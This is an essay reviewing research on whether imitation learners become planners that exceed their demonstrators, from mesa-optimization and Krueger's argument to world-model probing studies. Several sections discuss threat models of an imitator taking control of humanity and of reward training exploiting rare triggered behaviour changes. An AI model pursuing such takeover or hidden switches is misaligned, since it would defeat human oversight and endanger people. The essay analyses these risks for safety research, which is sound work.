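Suppose training supplies P = 1,000 bits of optimization, and producing a network that can do x = 20 bits of search uses f(x) = 400 of them. If there are N = 10 kinds of situation, a network without search gets 100 bits for each, while the searching network gets 60 + 20 = 80. If there are 100 kinds, the network without search gets 10 bits for each and the searching network gets 26. Search is better once N exceeds f(x)/x, which here is 20. Most chess positions after the opening are new, so we might expect search in chess. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and the true form of f is unknown.

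Compression is another reason a learner might become a planner. The list of turns through one long maze may take more bits than a general method for finding a path through any maze. A training process that strongly preferred short programs could therefore produce a network that solves all mazes even though it had only seen one. Predicting people, who often optimize, may also require machinery for reasoning about optimization, which the network could then use to optimize. This second reason applies more directly to imitators than to most other learners.

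Limits on computation weaken the case for a planner. A short search program can take a very long time to run, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that penalizing running time would push training toward rules of thumb worked out in advance. They also conjecture that the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. Every step in such a circuit needs its own component, so keeping the circuit small also keeps the computation short.

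The essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that the compression argument fails when the computing budget is fixed. Search uses computation and memory that the network could use to run a better policy. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, favors short programs too weakly, if at all, to make up for this. Training might instead produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics, though the essay addresses only explicit search and doesn't rule out other kinds of internal optimization.

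Computation constrains the planning horizon especially tightly. With 30 legal moves at every turn, looking three steps ahead means considering 27,000 lines of play, and looking eight steps ahead means 656 billion. Good players skip most of these lines, but the number left to consider still grows steeply with depth. No network could carry out the instruction "search until the game ends", even though it may be shorter than "search three steps".

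A transformer runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, so any planner inside it has to stop somewhere, whether or not training has taught it where Vera stops. If it has room for only two steps, the copy will see less far than she does. If it has room for five, stopping at three is one more thing to learn. A realistic version of Krueger's unlimited planner is therefore one that the network limits instead of the demonstrator. (The limit loosens when a model can store partial results, which Hubinger and colleagues list as favoring mesa-optimizers. A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back can do this.)

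### What the limit costs and what the data pay

Suppose two programs could explain Vera's play, and they are identical except that one has the extra instruction "stop at three steps", which makes it 3 bits longer. Before the learner sees any of her games, the odds favor the shorter program, the unlimited planner, by 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1.

In most positions the two planners recommend the same move, so her choice favors neither. But sometimes the move that looks best after three steps differs from the one that looks best after eight. Suppose that in such a position the bounded planner gives Vera's actual move a probability of 0.9 and the unlimited one gives it 0.1. The observation favors the bounded planner by a factor of 9, or log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. One such move is already enough to outweigh the limit's cost. In general, writing B for the bounded planner and U for the unlimited one, the balance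 after n moves is

$$\log_2 \frac{w(B \mid \text{data})}{w(U \mid \text{data})} = -3 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{B(a_i \mid s_i)}{U(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

where aᵢ is the move she made in position sᵢ. If she makes the bounded planner's move every time, the odds change as follows:

| Moves that separate the planners | Balance in bits | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | 8 to 1 for the unlimited planner |
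| 1 | 0.17 | 1.1 to 1 for the bounded planner |
| 2 | 3.34 | 10 to 1 for the bounded planner |
| 3 | 6.51 | 91 to 1 for the bounded planner |
| 5 | 12.85 | 7,381 to 1 for the bounded planner |

If the bounded planner describes her correctly, she will still make the other move one time in ten, which counts 3.17 bits the other way. The average gain is therefore 0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 = 2.54 bits per separating position. If only one position in a thousand separates the two, offsetting 3 bits takes about 1,200 positions on average, or some thirty games.

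Three bits may be far too few, though. A planner that searches to the end of the game needs only the rules and the goal of winning, so its program can be very short. A planner that stops after three steps also needs a way to evaluate unfinished positions, so its program must be longer, to include something like Vera's opinions about exposed kings and bad bishops. Suppose those opinions take 1,000 bits to describe. About 400 separating moves would still provide enough evidence to outweigh the extra length, and since Vera seldom plays perfect chess, a few dozen of her games should contain that many.

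Describing the limit takes the same number of bits however much data there is, while the evidence for it keeps growing. The chess experiments used Lichess data from about a billion games, so even a difference that appeared once in a million moves would have shown up tens of thousands of times. Krueger's argument therefore works only where the demonstrations almost never distinguish a planner with the limit from one without it.

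### Would the copy still pass for a person?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer Krueger's argument and five others that imitators of humans could cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept humanity's extinction. An imitator that did both would be a very bad imitation, and a good learner would be able to distinguish its behavior from a human's.

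They restate Krueger's argument in a strong form. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so the imitator will at some point explain some human actions as optimal. When asked to act in a similar context, it will then accomplish X optimally, which typically means taking control of humanity and using every available resource to ensure X.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the data contradict this explanation almost everywhere. Even people who try extremely hard, such as an author who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper, behave nothing like an agent that takes over the world to make sure it achieves its goal. They think the argument seems plausible because it uses "competence" to mean ordinary good sense in pursuit of a goal when describing the data, but world domination when drawing its conclusion.

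The imitator might explain its data with a mixed model, in which people act with their usual limitations in most contexts but optimally in a few. Cohen and Hutter call this a curiously cumbersome model of the dataset. It needs extra instructions to specify the exceptions, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. They also consider a dataset containing only optimal actions, and point out that people couldn't assemble one because they can't generally recognize optimal actions.

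Their reply is convincing about planners of this extreme kind. Nearly every recorded human action is a separating observation, so no plausible saving in program length could offset the evidence against such a planner. But the opening argument has a weak point, because no human has ever had the ability to take over the world. The records therefore contain no evidence about what people would do with that ability, and some might well use it. The reply rules out an imitator that schemes for power where people don't, but it gives less reason to rule out one that has somehow acquired an ability no demonstrator had.

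Cohen had made the central point to Krueger in their 2019 discussion. A Bayesian learner's hypotheses would include, for each goal, the hypothesis that the human is a superhuman planner pursuing that goal. The learner would rule out all of these hypotheses at once, because the human isn't taking over the world.

Krueger thought this a very good argument and hadn't decided whether it was decisive. But Krueger was imagining something closer to a deep neural network than to a Bayesian learner. Such a network may learn through a series of sudden insights, with something like memorization in between to handle cases the current insight doesn't fit. It might first discover that planning explains a lot of the data, and only later learn the limits and heuristics of human planning. Until then, it would plan, but not the way a human does.

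How much this matters depends on when training stops and what is in the data. Engineers usually deploy a network after training, and by then it may have learned the limits. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced algorithm will probably make a small change if it would turn a bad explanation into a better one. But the change lowers the training loss only if some of the data reveal the difference. A network that had learned Vera's limits in common openings but not in rare endgames would still be in Krueger's in-between period in those endgames, and further training on the same games might not help much.

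### A planner used only for prediction

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made an argument that doesn't rely on simplicity. If an imitator can simulate people reasoning about means and ends, it has that ability somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter add the step needed to make this alarming, which is that the internal reasoner would discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends.

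They again object that two kinds of reasoning are involved. To predict people, the imitator needs to simulate reasoning that is pretty good but a bit lazy. It has no apparent use for the kind of reasoning that would lead it to seize every resource it could.

They also point out that a means-end reasoner is a subroutine that takes a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do, and returns a plan. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers and the available actions are keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account. The subroutine returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something presses the keys. For its plan to take effect directly, the subroutine would have to treat writing values into its computer's memory as its available actions. Predicting a person never requires it to plan with those actions.

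This seems right as an objection to a subroutine that hijacks the imitator, but it doesn't rule out a planner that pursues Vera's own goal better than she does, without hijacking anything. When Vera's copy plays chess, the program around it plays the move that the copy predicts. If the copy predicts her move by calling an internal planner that searches five steps ahead where she searches three, the program plays the move found by the deeper search.

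### A few steps further in unfamiliar positions

A copy that looks five moves ahead would endanger nobody, so Cohen and Hutter had no need to discuss it. But it would still plan further ahead than Vera. It would also be much harder to detect than an agent seeking world domination, because it would usually make the same moves as her, and plenty of real people look five moves ahead.

Much of their reply still holds. Suppose Vera's recorded games contain many positions in which a three-step planner and a five-step planner would choose different moves, and she plays the three-step planner's move. The copy then meets an endgame unlike any in the records. To look further ahead there, it would need a rule such as "search three steps in familiar positions and five in strange ones". That rule is longer than "search three steps", so the preference for simplicity now favors keeping the limit, even in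 unfamiliar positions.

The result is different if the records never show the limit. Suppose our only records of Vera are her answers to puzzles in which White can force checkmate within three moves. A planner that searches three steps and one that searches as far as it can will give the same answers to all of them. When the copy starts playing whole games, the planner without a limit is therefore still favored by 8 to 1 in the earlier example, or in general by a ratio that depends on how much description the limit adds. Krueger's argument then holds, at least for a learner that resembles the ideal one and has enough computation for the longer search. Data like this might be fairly common, since people tend to record tasks they know how to finish.

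A network may also fail to learn the limit as a single rule. It may learn one set of heuristics for middlegames and another for endgames, with nothing that represents a three-step limit. It would then have no limit to apply in new positions, but it might have no general planner to apply either.

Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal learner can never fully rule out a sudden change of behavior in new situations. Any program that predicts Vera well has a variant with an added instruction to switch to a different plan after some event E that has never happened before. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of past data can distinguish them. If the added instruction takes Δ bits, the variant keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight, which is about one millionth for 20 bits.

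Such a small share hardly matters in an imitator that just samples its predictions, and low-temperature sampling would suppress it further. It matters more if the imitator is then trained with reinforcement learning. Developers often train a language model on reward while penalizing its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model. This is the average log-ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the base model's, taken over the trained model's actions.

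The imitator already assigns the altered behavior a probability of at least 2^−Δ, so a reward-trained policy can adopt that behavior completely while its KL divergence from the imitator totals at most Δ bits over its whole lifetime. Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this form for policies whose reward is arbitrarily close to the maximum. In their result, Δ is a small constant plus the lengths of programs that describe the reward, the event and a number used in the search for such a policy.

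More data barely helps. It can raise the penalty only because simple events occur, leaving more complex ones still to come. The complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred provably grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This fits an asymmetry in the cloning loss, which heavily penalizes a copy for giving almost no probability to moves Vera makes, but barely penalizes it for occasionally making moves she never would. If she never makes a certain move and her copy gives it a probability of 1%, the loss in that position rises by only 0.01 nats.

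The formal result concerns ideal learners, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a real one. They found that the base model Mixtral-8x7B tended not to rule out simple behaviors. When they trained an agent on reward while keeping it close to this model, the agent exploited that tendency. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. Any extra goal pursuit in this agent came from the reward training, though the base model, which is the imitator here, made it possible.

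### Telling a goal from a limitation

So far the argument has assumed that the learner can separate Vera's goal from her limits, keeping one and dropping the other. But her moves alone may not determine which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function that says what the person wants and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the person's policy π if

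$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so more data wouldn't help. Even so, every possible reward function fits, because for any R there is some planner that turns it into π. A preference for simple pairs looks like the obvious remedy. They show that it isn't enough, because several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
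- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what π says in each situation, and the planner always takes the greatest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what π says, and the planner always takes the worst immediate option.

The result holds because any pair that fits π can generate π by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each absurd pair is only a few lines of code longer than π, so its complexity is close to the minimum. A similar trick reverses the sign of any pair. If Vera wants to win and plans fairly well, someone who wants to lose and is correspondingly bad at losing will make all the same moves, and describing that person takes only slightly more code.

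All this holds for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible description of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify biases in detail. For instance, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the shortest program for someone's behavior were a recognizable planner with a recognizable goal, the sensible description would also be near the minimum complexity, but simplicity still wouldn't single it out.

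This doesn't matter for an exact copy, since all the pairs produce the same behavior, but it does when a learner replaces the planner. Suppose Vera misses an eight-move win. She may want to win but look only three moves ahead, or she may be an excellent planner who wants a good position in three moves' time and doesn't care what happens later. With unlimited foresight, the first Vera would find the eight-move win, but the second would play exactly as before, because her short horizon was part of what she wanted. The version of her that wants to lose would use the foresight to lose.

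Krueger's planner without limits is thus only one of several possible results when a learner keeps the goal and improves the planning. Better planning also wouldn't necessarily remove restraint. When Vera accepts her old teacher's offer of a draw, a learner might treat her courtesy as something she values or as a mistake in trying to win. Better planning would remove the courtesy only in the second case. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner can't choose between such readings without assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that it can't get these assumptions from observing people. Human text is full of statements about what people want and which of their actions were mistakes. A language model could learn to predict these statements as well, but it would still need some assumption about which of them to believe.

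### An imitator that asks when unsure

Both the bounded and the unlimited planner might fit everything that Vera has done so far. A learner could ask her instead of guessing which one is right. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator that does this and proved that it rarely causes events that its demonstrator would almost never cause.

The imitator keeps a weighted collection of models of the demonstrator and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it uses only the top models. A model counts as a top model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any top model gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These lowest probabilities usually add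 up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator lets the demonstrator choose and learns from the choice.

In a position with two reasonable moves, a retreat and a rook sacrifice, suppose the bounded planner gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the unlimited planner gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The copy plays each move with the lower of its two probabilities, which is 0.1 for both, and asks Vera the remaining 80% of the time. If the bounded planner is the right model of her, each answer adds an average of 2.54 bits of evidence for it over the unlimited planner. After a few answers the unlimited planner drops out of the top set, and the copy begins to play the retreat with probability 0.9 and the sacrifice with probability 0.1, without asking.

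As long as the true model of Vera is in the top set, the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to a move can't be higher than her own. If she would sacrifice the rook one time in 100, the copy acting alone will do so at most one time in 100, however far ahead its other models plan. The chance that the true model stays in the set forever is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's starting weight. If w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, this bound is 99%.

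From this, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda derive an upper bound on the probability of any bad event within a given number of steps, provided the true model stays in the set. The bound goes to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator goes to zero. It does not guarantee that the imitator can do everything the demonstrator can.

In a simulation illustrating the method, an imitator learned to copy a travel agent whose clients would quit if their restaurant recommendations followed the wrong pattern. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever quit.

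The guarantee depends on four demanding conditions. The demonstrator must remain available, although the probability of asking it for help falls toward zero. One of the models must be exactly right, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic in many contexts. The designer must choose α well, which requires guessing how much weight the right model started with. And the world must respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

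The proven limits are also very loose. The paper bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, over the imitator's whole lifetime, by

$$|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where |A| is the number of available actions. For 30 chess moves and the values of α and w above, this comes to about 7 × 10²⁰, which allows far more questions than anyone could answer. The travel-agent runs suggest that the method can do much better than its proof, but that was a small artificial problem with the right answer among the candidates.

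Cohen and colleagues later proposed this cautious imitator as a safer policy for reward-trained agents to stay close to. They could not test this because the exact method takes too much computation and nobody yet has a suitable approximation. Ordinary behavioral cloning fits a single policy that specifies an action in every position, including those where a bounded planner and an unlimited one would act differently.

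## Does learning to predict actions produce a world model, and does a world model produce planning?

A copy that looked further ahead than Vera would need to work out where moves lead, and it would have to learn this from a list of moves. Researchers call an internal representation of an environment's state and how that state changes a world model, and the copy would need one. They use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

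Three abilities matter for planning: representing the present state, such as where the pieces are on a board; predicting what would follow from each possible action; and choosing among those actions by how well their consequences serve a goal. A network can have some of these abilities without the others.

### Why a copy would keep track of the board

Suppose a counter sits on a line of five squares. Each turn it moves left, moves right or stays put, and it never leaves the line. Someone trains a network to predict the next move from a record of the moves alone, without the squares. Ten moves can make up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different histories, but the counter can only be on one of five squares, and its square determines which moves are possible. A network that infers the square has five cases to learn instead of tens of thousands.

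In general, if a demonstrator's choice depends on the history h only through the state s(h), then

$$p(a \mid h) = p(a \mid s(h))$$

and computing the state is the economical way to predict the action. The training loss doesn't mention the state at all. But the written record of a chess game is also just a list of moves, and it is hard to see how a network could predict Vera's next one in an unfamiliar game without some idea of where the pieces are.

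But this tracking lowers the loss only where it improves the prediction. If Vera would play the same way in two positions, telling them apart doesn't lower her copy's loss.

### A board learned from games without a purpose

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for such a state in networks that predict Othello moves, in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colors of discs that may have flipped several times since they were placed.

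Li and colleagues trained one network on about 112,000 games, most of them from championships, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Both networks learned by imitation alone, predicting the next move from the earlier ones. Neither received the rules, a picture of the board or any reward. The most probable next move was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship network and 0.01% of the time for the random-game network, compared with 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorization, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

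They then trained probes to read the content of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong in the random-game network and 9.4% in the championship network. They got about 26% wrong in an untrained network, so the other two networks had learned to represent the board during training.

To find out whether the network used this board, they changed its activations partway through a computation until the probe decoded a different color for one disc. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the intervention had no effect. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

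Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. The random-game network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Because the players alternate, the same internal direction represents black on one turn and white on the next. With the labels changed to "mine" and "yours", linear probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares. Adding a single direction to the activations then flipped a disc in the network's representation of the board, leaving 0.10 errors per position.

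Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the board layout.

The network trained on random games represented the current state of the board but had no goal. Nobody in those games was trying to win, so the best prediction spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves. A policy that picks evenly among its options scores zero on maximum entropy goal-directedness, whatever goal we test it for. Yet this network learned a more accurate representation of the board than the other network did, and its predictions depended on that representation.

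It also had less need to predict consequences than one might think. Nanda and colleagues could read off which discs the latest move had flipped, but that is the consequence of a move already made, not of one under consideration. And from about the thirtieth move on, the network often had the legal moves ready before it had computed the full board, presumably because simpler rules suffice when few squares are empty. (Altering the board still altered its predictions in those late positions, so the rules seem to work alongside the board rather than replace it.)

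### Good predictions from a bad map

A probe can find a board or street map in a network that is right in most places but too incoherent to plan with. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with Manhattan taxi routes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks from scratch, using only imitation, to predict the next direction in a route given its start and destination. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random wandering.

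For new pairs of addresses, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. To test whether the network had a coherent map, Vafa and colleagues took two different routes to the same corner, with the same destination still ahead. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones after each. They also tested detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random and checking whether it still reached the destination.

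| Training routes | Predicted turn is legal | Probe finds current corner | Treats two routes to one corner alike | Arrives when 10% of turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Replacing one turn in a hundred cut the first network's success from 99% to 69%. Even the network trained on random routes had an inaccurate map. When Vafa and colleagues drew the streets its routes implied, some ran in impossible directions or crossed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the network's own error rate gave a far more sensible map, so occasional errors by a network with an otherwise good map can't explain these streets.

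They found the same pattern when they ran these tests on the Othello networks of Li and colleagues. When different openings led to the same board, the network trained on random games treated them alike 98% of the time, while the one trained on championship games almost never did. The researchers also replaced one move in ten with a random legal move. The network trained on random games still produced legal games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the one trained on championship games.

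In both settings, the networks that copied purposeful behavior had the worse world models. Part of this difference is probably an artifact of the data and tests. The random datasets were much larger, with 91 million routes against 2.9 million shortest ones. The tests also use roundabout routes that a shortest-route network was not trained on, and one measure penalizes a network for giving low probability to legal turns that its demonstrators would never take. But part of the difference may be real, because people who know where they are going stay on good routes, so their records rarely show what happens elsewhere. A network that copied only grandmasters would learn the least about the positions that grandmasters avoid, and an imitator would need to know about some of those to improve on its demonstrators.

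A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead tested how a trained network generalizes when it learns a new task from a little data. They trained a network to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems. Then they trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law would extend these examples correctly, but this one produced nonsensical force laws that differed for each sample of solar systems.

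Othello networks did little better on such tests. After further training to output the board, a network often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network recovers enough of the board to calculate the legal next moves. This is roughly what we should expect, because the loss doesn't reward distinguishing boards that have the same legal next moves.

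This conflicts less with the earlier probing results than it seems to. A probe that is right on 99% of squares would get all 64 right only 53% of the time if its errors were independent. Also, a probe checks whether the information is present, while the newer test checks whether the network relies on it in a new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, responded to the planetary result by changing how the network learns. The original network received each coordinate as a label for one of 7,000 narrow bins, and at the start of training the labels of neighboring bins were no more related than those of distant bins. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly (R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), and a network can't find a law that depends on distance without good distances. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as plain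 numbers, with a little noise so that the network learned to tolerate its own errors.

The model then learned different things depending on how many past positions it received. With the last 100, it encoded the shape of Kepler's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and forces less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, which are enough to apply Newton's laws but not to fit an ellipse, it encoded the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999).

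The reply shows that ordinary transformers can learn something like Newton's mechanics from prediction alone, but it gives less reason to think that they will. The network with the long history learned to fit ellipses and predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing by prediction error would have favored it. An ellipse-fitter can continue an orbit, but it has little basis for predicting what happens if something pushes the planet. Planning requires predictions of this kind, because a planner has to know what would happen if it did something the records don't contain.

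### Forecasting what the demonstrator will bring about

Some recent robot controllers explicitly predict the future. These controllers, called world-action models, first predict what the scene will look like shortly, for example as a stretch of video, and then infer the action that would lead there. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that if such a controller learned from demonstrations alone, then under ideal conditions it acts exactly like a plain clone, even though choosing actions based on a predicted future resembles planning.

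The proof is short. Let h be the history, y the future and a the action, and let p be the distribution in the demonstrations. The controller draws a future from p(y | h) and then an action from p(a | h, y). Its overall policy is

$$\int p(y \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, y)\, dy = p(a \mid h)$$

which is the demonstrator's own rate of choosing that action. The predicted future drops out.

We can check this with Vera, who captured the knight in 70% of her games and retreated in 30%. Suppose she won 60% of the games in which she captured and 40% of those in which she retreated. She would then have won 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of her games overall, capturing in 0.42/0.54 = 78% of her wins and in 0.28/0.46 = 61% of her other games. A world-action copy predicts a win 54% of the time. It captures 78% of the time when it predicts a win and 61% of the time when it doesn't, so it captures 0.54 × 0.78 +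 0.46 × 0.61 = 70% of the time overall, just as Vera does.

A planner would instead use these figures to compare how often she wins after each move, 60% after capturing against 40% after the alternative, and would always capture. Yu calls this world-model policy learning. The controller predicts the outcome of each candidate action and picks the action with the best predicted outcome. If the predictions are exact, the planner improves on the demonstrator by as much as the best available policy would.

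Yu shows that the planner's figures can be recovered from the imitator's by Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid h, a) = \frac{p(y \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, y)}{p(a \mid h)}$$

For the capture, this gives 0.54 × 0.78 / 0.70 = 0.60. So a perfect world-action model of Vera contains what a planner would need in this position, but imitating her never requires the comparison.

Even these figures may mislead a planner. If Vera never sacrifices a rook here, her games contain no information about how often the sacrifice would win. Or she may sacrifice only when she can see that her opponent is tired, which the games' records omit. Sacrifices would then win often in the records, though they might lose against rested opponents. In Yu's terms, the frequency of winning when she sacrificed need not equal the frequency of winning if one were to sacrifice.

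Yu's main separation result states the first of these problems as a theorem. It uses two possible worlds and two actions. The demonstrator always takes the safe action, which gives a reward of 1/2 in both worlds. The other action gives 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad one. The demonstrations are identical in both worlds, so a learner that sees only them must take the untried action with the same probability q in each. Its average reward falls short of the best policy's by (1 − q)/2 in the good world and q/2 in the bad one. The larger shortfall is at least 1/4 for any q, and it is 1/2 for an exact clone, which never tries the other action. A learner that can try the action once can identify the world from the reward and match the best policy afterward.

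The equivalence between clones and world-action copies rests on several assumptions. Both must see the same history when they act, and both must learn from the same demonstrations with no experiments of their own. The networks must be able to represent the true probabilities and must find them exactly. And the controller has to sample its futures in proportion to their probability. A copy of Vera that always assumed the most probable future, a win, would capture 78% of the time. (For the copy's whole games to match hers, the history must also contain everything she based her choices on.)

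An imitator may still plan internally. Yu also proves that any controller with an internal forecast behaves identically to some policy without one, so the theorem constrains an ideal copy's behavior but not how the copy produces it. The copy may plan in order to predict Vera, but imitation gives it no reason to rank moves by their consequences any better than she does. When a real network improves on its demonstrators, we should therefore look for the cause in how it departs from the ideal or how someone samples from it, not in its ability to predict the future.

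### The theorem that general agents contain world models

One theorem can seem to tie world models and goals more closely together. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that anyone can give a goal, such as "reach this state, then that one". The depth n of a goal is the number of steps of this kind it contains. They assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that one can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. If P is the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, the error of the estimate is at most

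$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and 0.03 for goals of depth 501.

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which it chooses. For example, suppose a lever pays out with an unknown probability. We ask the agent to bring about either "at most 30 payouts in 100 pulls" or "more than 30", and its first action commits it to one or the other. A competent agent picks the more likely option. If we repeat this with 40, 50 and so on, we can estimate roughly how often the lever pays out from the number at which the agent switches its choice. An agent with no information about the lever would be very unlikely to choose well every time.

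The theorem holds for environments with finitely many states, fixed rules and no hidden information, in which every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to settings where the agent can't see everything. Richens and colleagues ran an experiment in a 20-state environment with agents trained on records of random actions. The researchers could recover fairly accurate transition probabilities from an agent even when it failed completely at some goals, as long as it did well on average.

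Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfectly short-sighted agent, one that considers only the next step, need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. So a world model is necessary only for agents that pursue many goals over a long horizon.

The theorem shows that competence at many goals requires a world model, but not that a system with a world model must be an agent. A street map, for example, contains the information a driver needs but has no destination. The Othello network trained on random games is a learned example of a model without a goal, at least for the present state of the board. The agents in the theorem don't have goals of their own either, since each goal is given to them from outside. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

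The theorem is most useful here as a limit on imitators, since a copy can't reliably carry out many kinds of long plans without an accurate model of where actions lead. The taxi network's failure after a single detour roughly fits this limit. To plan further than its demonstrators in general, and not just in a few rehearsed situations, an imitator must first learn more about the consequences of actions than its demonstrators' choices required.

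### When perfect plans teach a shortcut

A learner can fail to learn planning even from a demonstrator who plans perfectly. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple task that shows this. The task uses a path-star graph, which has a starting point and several arms, each a chain of numbered points. The network reads a shuffled list of all the links between points, along with the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from start to goal.

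In a star centered at 7 with three arms, 3–12–9, 15–4–20 and 8–1–16, the correct path to the goal 20 is 7, 15, 4, 20. Only the step from 7 to 15 requires a choice, and making it requires tracing the arm back from 20 to 4 to 15. Each later step only requires finding the link that starts where the last one ended.

In ordinary next-token training, the network is given the correct earlier part of the answer whenever it predicts the next point. So it learns to predict 4 by looking up what follows 15, and 20 by looking up what follows 4. This works perfectly without using the goal, but it removes the training signal that could have taught planning. Without the 15 in its input, the network could have learned to find the 4 by looking one link back from the goal, and then to find the 15 by looking two links back. With the shortcut available, it never needs to learn the one-link step, so it has to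 learn the whole backward chain at once from its errors on a single token, the 15.

Learning to predict actions generally doesn't produce planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested transformers and Mamba, a newer kind of network, on graphs where several arms lead out from a starting point and only one reaches the goal. Both chose an arm at random, so with three arms they would be right one time in three. The average loss is still low, because the network predicts every later step with near certainty and loses only ln 3 = 1.10 nats on the first. When it picks the wrong arm, it follows that arm to the end, so a single step from the middle of the path would look planned.

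The training data contained only correct plans and there was no reward, so this is pure imitation. A perfect copy of the demonstrator would solve the task, because the graph and the goal always determine the right first step. Training therefore failed to find that copy, whereas Yu's theorem assumes it has been found.

Training differently on the same correct paths can fix the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier part of the answer in the network's input with meaningless filler tokens, so the network had to predict the whole path from the graph and the goal. This removes the shortcut, and it let networks solve some of the graphs on which ordinary training had failed. Training the network to write the path backwards from the goal also worked, but more because it removed the need for planning than because it taught the network to plan, since each step back along an arm is a simple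 lookup.

Later work found other remedies. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief State Transformer*, trained a network to predict both the token that follows a prefix and the token that precedes a suffix, and it solved the star graphs. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got ordinary language-model architectures to solve the task in several ways, and traced much of its difficulty to its minimal design, which has one decision and no easier version of it to learn from first. Human text contains decisions of many levels of difficulty, so a language model may be able to learn from the easier ones first.

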